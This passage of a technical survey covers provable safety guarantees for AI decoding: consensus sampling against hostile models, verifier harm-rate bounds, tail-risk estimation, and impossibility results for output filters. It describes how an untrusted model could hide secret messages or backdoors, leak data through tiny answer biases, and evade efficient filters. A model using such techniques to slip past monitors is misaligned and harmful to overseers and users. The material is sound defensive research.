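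The stricter variant is the better choice for safety. It would keep a one-in-a-million harm below 1 per cent with a total budget of 9.2 nats, or 0.046 per token over 200 tokens. This per-token allowance is about half the smallest in the experiments, so it may be achievable for short replies, though the output would be much closer to the safe model's.

### Consensus sampling

Anchored decoding requires knowing which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that at least $s$ of $m$ models are safe, without specifying which. One motivation is steganography, hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text or images. Some hidden messages provably cannot be detected by inspecting the output, but the model that inserts one assigns that output a much higher probability than other models do.

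In each round, the decoder picks one of the models at random and has it write a complete text $x$. All $m$ models then score the text. The decoder accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities of } x}{\text{average of all } m \text{ probabilities of } x}.$$

If it accepts nothing in $N$ rounds, it abstains. Suppose there are three possible replies, of which C is harmful, and two of the three models are safe:

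| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Safe model 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Hostile model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.01 |
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 60% | 3% |

Returning the text of a randomly chosen model would produce C 34 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling with ten rounds produces C 2.5 per cent of the time and abstains 0.6 per cent of the time.

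The proof of the risk bound is short. The chance of proposing $x$ in a given round is the average of all $m$ probabilities, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance rule. Each round therefore returns $x$ with probability $g(x)$, the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, and $N$ rounds return it with probability at most $N\,g(x)$. For any group of $s$ models, $g(x)$ is no larger than the group's average probability for $x$. Summing over the harmful set gives

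$$\pi(H)\le N\times\text{the average harm rate of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

The decoder uses neither a definition of $H$ nor the identity of the safe models.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that the untrusted models have no more influence than an adversary who looks at $N$ texts from the safe models and either picks one or abstains. This choice can convey at most $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten rounds. It can multiply the chance of any harm by at most $N$, just as picking the best of $n$ texts from one trusted model can multiply it by at most $n$.

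### Abstention and its alternatives

Let $Z$ now be the sum of $g(x)$ over all texts, which is the chance that a single round returns a text. The decoder abstains if all $N$ rounds return nothing, which happens with probability $(1-Z)^N$. If $Z$ is 0.2 and $N$ is 10, it abstains 11 per cent of the time. The ten rounds multiply the risk by at most ten, and the exact limit, $(1-(1-Z)^N)/Z$, is lower, at about 4.5.

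A hostile model can lower $Z$ by giving no probability to anything the safe models write. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a majority of the models are safe, $Z$ is still at least the overlap of the safe models divided by $s$. When two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, $Z$ may be only 0.1, and the decoder may abstain 35 per cent of the time after ten rounds.

No other method does better on both risk and abstention. A decoder that always answers but whose output distribution differs from $g(x)/Z$ must give some text $x$ more probability than $g(x)/Z$. If the safe models are the $s$ models that give $x$ the least probability, then $x$ is more than $1/Z$ times as likely as it is under their average. The distribution $g(x)/Z$ never exceeds that factor, so it has the best worst case among decoders that always answer. Stopping after $N$ rounds makes the decoder abstain part of the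 time, which scales its risk down in proportion.

A later variant, reliable consensus sampling, removes abstention, but the optimality result limits what any method that always answers can guarantee. With $Z=0.001$, such a method cannot guarantee a factor below 1,000, whereas ten rounds of ordinary consensus sampling keep the factor at ten but abstain 99 per cent of the time. If the models have nothing in common, $Z$ is zero and a method that always answers cannot guarantee any finite factor.

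A system could also pass the prompt to a single trusted model whenever consensus sampling abstains. The total risk is then at most the trusted model's risk plus $N$ times the average risk of the safest models. But this requires knowing which model to trust, and users would often get that weaker model's answer.

### Copying despite near access-freeness

A different objection is that near access-freeness doesn't prevent what it was designed to prevent. Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the minimum construction can recite a protected work word for word. The user only has to describe the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A request for rhymed advice on making one's way in life, for example, could return the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

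The counterexample uses a training method that stores every work under a description of its ideas. The model trained on the half with the book always outputs the book in response to the request. The other model was not trained on the book and gives it a tiny but nonzero probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every text except the book, so after rescaling, the book has a probability of 1.

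Cohen points out that this doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. Their limit is $1/Z$, which is very large on this prompt because the overlap $Z$ is almost zero. The construction has a separate limit for each prompt and still answers when that limit is too large to be useful. Consensus sampling with the same two models and $s=1$ would almost always abstain instead. With ten rounds, it would output the book at most ten times as often as the second model does.

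A real training method is unlikely to store works this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But the example shows that a provider should check the overlap on each prompt, because overlap can be high on average but low on the prompts that matter most.

### Many queries

A limit on each reply may also fail to control what a user can assemble from many replies. Cohen proves that for any $k > 0$, a model can be $k$-near access-free on every prompt and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set. The safe reference model in the proof produces only random bits.

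A model can leak a secret through small biases in its answers, even with a cap of 0.01 bits. Where the safe model would answer "1" with probability 0.5, the capped model can do so with probability 0.5035 or 0.4965, depending on one bit of the secret. An observer can then infer that bit with 99.9 per cent confidence from about 200,000 answers. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the secret.

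How much this matters for safety depends on the harm. If a single reply can cause it, the risks of separate replies add up. With ten rounds of consensus sampling and a baseline risk of one in a million per reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 prompts is at most 1 per cent. If the harm requires a particular combination of replies, the factors multiply, so ten replies with a factor of ten each can make that combination up to ten billion times as likely. A provider could set one budget for everything a user asks, but the decoder would have to rely increasingly on the safe model as the budget ran out.

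Cohen's own proposal covers the whole interaction between user and model. A training method is *clean* if any user who would be very unlikely to copy a work with a model trained without that work is also unlikely to copy it with the real model. Differential privacy, which uses a parameter $\varepsilon$ to limit how much any single document can affect training, provides this guarantee if each protected work appears in at most one document. The chance of copying is then at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the number of protected works times the user's chance of copying without access. With $\varepsilon=5$ and 200,000 works, this bound guarantees a chance of copying below 10 per cent only if the user's chance without access is below about three in a billion.

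### Overlap between independent models

The most serious practical problem for consensus sampling is that good models may have little overlap on long texts. In one experiment by Kalai and colleagues, two safe sources each wrote 64 random bits, with a 0.5 probability of writing a 1 for the first source and 0.52 for the second. Their distributions overlap by about 87 per cent. With 6,400 bits the overlap would fall to 11 per cent, and with 64,000 bits to less than one in a million. Two language models with slightly different punctuation habits could lose overlap in the same way.

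The factor of $N$ does not grow with text length, but the decoder abstains more often on long texts. Applying the same rule to each token would avoid most abstentions, but the worst-case factors would multiply from token to token. The same happens when a decoder redraws rejected tokens from the draft model.

Kalai and colleagues reply that models often adapt to what they have already written, so any good model tends to keep the punctuation style a text starts with. They expect more overlap for short or tightly constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. They also suggest creating overlap on purpose, for instance by having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the reply. The paper doesn't test these proposals on language models.

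Its image experiment doesn't test them either. Kalai and colleagues used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens, with 30 prompts and a third source that hid a credit card number in every image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Because there were only 30 prompts, the results are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12 per cent.

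Models that share data and training methods overlap more, but they may also share faults, which would undermine the reason for using several models. Models from different developers are more likely to fail on different prompts, and an attacker would need to plant the same backdoor in more than $m-s$ of them. Using different developers helps less against jailbreaks, because some work on many models, whoever trained them. Even the $s$ safest models may comply with such a prompt, and a limit of ten times their average harm rate then offers no protection.

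## How safe is the verifier itself

If a decoder produces harmful text at most ten times as often as a trusted model, its safety depends on how often the trusted model does so. Tests of the trusted model can give an upper bound on that rate, $h=p(H)$, at a stated confidence level.

### Ten thousand clean replies

Suppose testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from those they expect users to send, the reference answers each one once, and a judge finds no harmful reply. If the true harm rate is $h$, the chance of $n$ harmless replies in a row is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

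$$h\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If none of 10,000 replies is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 3.0 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides the 5 per cent between the two ends of an interval and gives 3.7 in 10,000. A single harmful reply would raise the one-sided limit to 4.7 in 10,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million replies, none of them harmful.

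The limit applies to the average over that distribution of prompts. A model that always complies with 3 prompts in 10,000, and never otherwise misbehaves, could produce the same test result. An attacker would look for those prompts. Testing on a collection of jailbreaks gives a limit for that collection, but the limit may not hold for new attacks.

If the judge catches only half of all harmful replies, the limit doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the miss rate of such a judge by applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number of known attacks it lets through. The method tests $N$ different instructions for the judge on the same examples, so it divides the permitted error probability by $N$ because one of them may look good by luck. Anyone who tests several verifiers and keeps the best one needs the same correction.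 With 20 candidates, 10,000 clean replies from the chosen verifier give a limit of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3.

### From relative to absolute

Many of the relative guarantees described earlier have the form

$$\pi(H)\le M\,h+\delta,$$

with a factor $M$, an additive term $\delta$, or both. Exact verification has $M=1$ and $\delta=0$. The inequality holds for every prompt, so it also holds for averages over prompts, and the measured limit can take the place of $h$. The confidence stays at 95 per cent because the relative part is a theorem.

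| Relative guarantee | Limit on harm after 10,000 clean replies | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Factor of 10 plus 0.0001 | 0.31% | 0.011% |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1.03% | 1.0001% |
| KL of 0.1 nats | 2.8% | 1.2% |

More testing lowers the purely multiplicative limits in proportion. It can't bring a limit below its additive term, and it lowers the KL limit only slowly.

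Developers could also skip the theorem and test the finished decoder. Ten thousand clean replies from the decoder give a limit of 3 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit from a relative guarantee with a factor of 10. The relative guarantee is more useful when the decoder's test results might not carry over, since a developer may replace the draft model every few weeks or a hostile draft model may behave well until deployment. If the guarantee holds for any draft model, it still applies in both cases.

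### Risk over many queries

If each query independently has a chance $h$ of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ queries is $1-(1-h)^n$. When $h$ is 3 in 10,000, that chance is 26 per cent after 1,000 queries and 95 per cent after 10,000. A test that finds no harmful replies therefore gives little assurance about a service that handles far more queries than the test did.

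In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a service with a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million. The service produces one harmful reply a day on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one on any given day. At a billion queries a day, the same rate gives an average of 1,000 harmful replies a day.

The replies in a conversation depend on each other, but a similar calculation works if the limit holds after every possible history. If each reply is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, a conversation of 20 replies is safe with probability at least $0.99^{20}$, or 82 per cent, and one of 100 replies with probability at least 37 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping similar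 conversation states, bounding the risk within each group and in moves between groups, and tracking how the margin of safety changes. In tests on six models, measured safety exceeded the certified level.

### Why greedy tests miss rare harm

Many safety tests generate one reply per prompt at temperature zero. Angell and colleagues compared this with sampling 10,000 replies per prompt at temperature 1, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no jailbreak added. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

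| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model refuses 99.9 per cent of the time, its greedy reply will almost certainly be a refusal, so the test records no harm. Sampling can also change which of two models looks safer, as it did here after about 1,000 replies per request.

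Some of the increase may come from false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one reply in 63 per cent of requests. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that this judge is more accurate. If its false-alarm rate were the same for every model and request, that rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000, and false alarms would account for at most 18 percentage points of the increase.

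Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic tests underestimate rare dangerous replies. They add that deterministic decoding makes an attack easy to repeat once someone has found it. A greedy test measures the right distribution if the service decodes greedily, but its result can't serve as $h$ for a decoder that samples.

### Estimating small probabilities

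Measuring a rare harm by brute-force sampling takes many replies. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its hidden state. They give each harmful reply a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is now the unsafe version's distribution, and each harmless reply a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p(H)$. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blend the two models' next-token distributions or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

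This estimate comes without an upper limit. It also has the weakness of importance weights described earlier, so it will usually be too low if the unsafe version almost never writes some kind of harm that the original can produce. The comparison with brute force left out every request for which 10,000 replies contained no harm, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request.

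The estimates varied greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45 per cent under the worst paraphrase. A limit on $h$ for one prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

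They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share $s$ of queries has a harm probability above some threshold, at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds it with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. Estimates from 30 per cent of the paraphrases predicted the rest well. This was an easier test than predicting new requests, because the split was random and paraphrases of the same request could appear in both parts.

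### Bounds that hold with certainty

Nazeri and colleagues compute a bound that needs no confidence level, but it is a lower bound on a model's chance of harm on one fixed prompt.

Their algorithm searches the tree of possible replies. It repeatedly extends the prefix with the highest score, which combines the prefix's probability with the similarity between the model's hidden state and a direction typical of harmful replies. Whenever the oracle labels a prefix harmful, the algorithm adds that prefix's exact probability to a running total. This total is always a lower bound on $p(H)$, although the bound is smaller if the score is a poor guide.

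The reported experiments include prompting Phi-4 about an explosive's ingredients, and Llama 3.2 3B about explosives, breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and robbing a bank. Replies were at most 128 tokens. In the first three cases, the oracle was a short list of words, so the certified event is that one of those words appears in the reply.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the lower bounds on the probability of harm ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced only about 11 to 95 complete replies and found no harm, which gave upper limits of 3.8 to 28 per cent. For Llama and the explosives prompt at temperature 1, the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to 5 per cent. These results show that harm is possible and provide examples for further training, but they can't supply the upper limit on $h$ that a relative guarantee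 needs.

A related method bounds the harm probability from above and below with certainty. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) always extend the most probable unfinished reply and pass each finished one to the oracle. This probability is at least the total probability of the replies found harmful, and at most that total plus the probability of all replies still unresolved. They prove that no other order of extension resolves all replies above a given probability with fewer model calls.

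They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined a request with system instructions designed to elicit harm, and replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. When the task was to reveal leaked email addresses, the average harm probability for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was between 48.3 and 48.7 per cent. For toxic text, where many more phrasings are possible, it was between 9 and 32 per cent.

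Such gaps are hard to close. On insecure code, the gap for the same model was 39 percentage points when the search resolved every reply above 1 per cent probability, 25 points at 0.1 per cent and 15 points at 0.01 per cent. Each step took about five times as many model calls as the one before. If this pattern continued, a gap of 3 in 10,000 would take about 13 more steps. Plain sampling can establish a small upper limit on $h$ with far less computation, although its result holds only with a stated confidence.

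The certificates are more informative when the risk is high. Wadhwa and colleagues used them with the Clopper–Pearson formula to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts in the email task make each model leak an address more than 10 per cent of the time. If one of these models were the verifier, a guarantee of at most ten times its harm rate would give no protection on those prompts, because the bound would exceed 100 per cent.

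### When filtering is intractable

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on using a separate filter, instead of a safe reference, to block a model's harmful output. They define a filter as a program outside the model. A prompt filter reads the user's request, an output filter reads both the request and the reply, and each passes or rejects what it reads. The filter's designers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights. It must also let harmless requests or replies through, since otherwise it could reject everything.

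The paper has five main theorems:

| What the filter does | Which filters fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | those that run much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Checks prompts, when the model and the attacker share a secret key | all polynomial-time filters | one-way functions |
| Checks prompts, when the model has a published encryption key | all polynomial-time filters | public-key encryption |
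| Checks outputs | all efficient filters, even with more computing time than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Rewrites prompts within permitted limits | efficient filters | a watermark that survives the rewriting |

A polynomial-time program's running time grows no faster than some power of its input's size, which is the usual formal meaning of "efficient". One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers generally believe that both exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof for prompt filters uses a time-lock puzzle that a quantum computer could break.

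All the proofs depend on the fact that an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key or enough computing time. Ordinary language leaves many choices of wording that could equally well be random. If a filter can't tell whether those choices are random or carry an encrypted message, it must treat a harmful text like a harmless one.

The theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't apply to a verifier at least as strong as the generator. The results with keys apply to stronger filters, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. The theorem about output filters also covers stronger filters, and it doesn't require such a model. It states that for every model $M$ of a suitable kind, there is another model $M'$ and a standard of harm by which the outputs of $M'$ are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from outputs of $M$. Neither the filter nor the models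 have access to this standard when they run. Ball and colleagues compare this to real situations where the harm in a complicated business plan may become clear only after someone carries it out.

These results show what can exist, not that a filter must fail on any model now in use. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. They also argue that if a filter is as capable as the model, there is little reason to use the untrusted model. Speed is one reason to do so, as in speculative decoding.

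The output theorem does not limit an exact verifier, because an exact verifier does not need to recognise harm. If $M$ is the trusted target and $M'$ drafts, exact verification produces text with the distribution of $M$. In the formal version of the theorem, the new standard of harm agrees with the original on almost all outputs of $M$, so the text's rate of harm by the new standard is almost the same as $M$'s rate by the original. A verifier that only checks whether each token is plausible does not give this protection, because the outputs of $M'$ are made of plausible tokens. If $M'$ is itself the target, exact verification reproduces its hidden harm.

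### Harm that no single output reveals

The difference between judging a text and controlling its probability also matters for hidden messages, because no efficient inspection can find some of them. Under a trusted model, however, the chance that a text decodes to a particular 67-bit message should be about $2^{-67}$. A decoder with a factor of 10 can raise this chance at most tenfold, to less than one in $10^{19}$.

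The guarantee is weak for short messages. The random-bit experiment by Kalai and colleagues included a hostile source that hid secrets of 1 to 16 bits. The safe source, which produced uniformly random bits, matched a one-bit secret half the time by chance, so no multiple of that rate is a useful limit. Leaks can also add up over many replies. At about 3.5 bits per reply, the limit for ten rounds of consensus sampling, 20 replies could leak a 67-bit number. With exact verification, the draft model can't leak anything through the text, because the text has the same distribution whatever the draft model knows.

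Planted flaws in computer code are similar. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that some vulnerabilities cannot be found by inspection in any reasonable time, and mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST that later turned out to contain a National Security Agency backdoor. A trusted model is very unlikely to write a flaw that matches one attacker's secret key, so a multiplicative bound keeps such flaws rare. The bound does much less to prevent common mistakes. In tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, for each model, at least 27 per cent of adversarial prompts produced recognisably insecure code more than 10 per cent of the time. A content check helps with these mistakes because it can search for known patterns.

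Answers that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined. A user might ask for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate questions, and a filter that checks one answer at a time would not block any of the answers. Kalai and colleagues list harms from multiple interactions among those their guarantee does not cover.

Exact verification preserves the target model's distribution over a whole conversation, because the user's next message depends only on what the user has already seen. An untrusted draft therefore can't make a harmful combination of replies more likely. Relaxed guarantees lack this property because their factors multiply from reply to reply. But the target model may itself answer all the individually harmless questions. Then $p(H)$ for the combination is close to 1, and even an exact guarantee offers no protection. A content check that reads the full history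 could do better, unless the user spreads the questions over several accounts.

Some harms concern how outputs vary between people. When a model rejects loan applications from one group more often than from another, each rejection may look reasonable by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that no set of unsafe outputs can represent such a disparity. A distributional guarantee can still limit it. If the decoder stays within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the trusted model on every prompt, each group's rejection rate differs from the trusted model's by at most one percentage point, and the gap between two groups grows by at most two.
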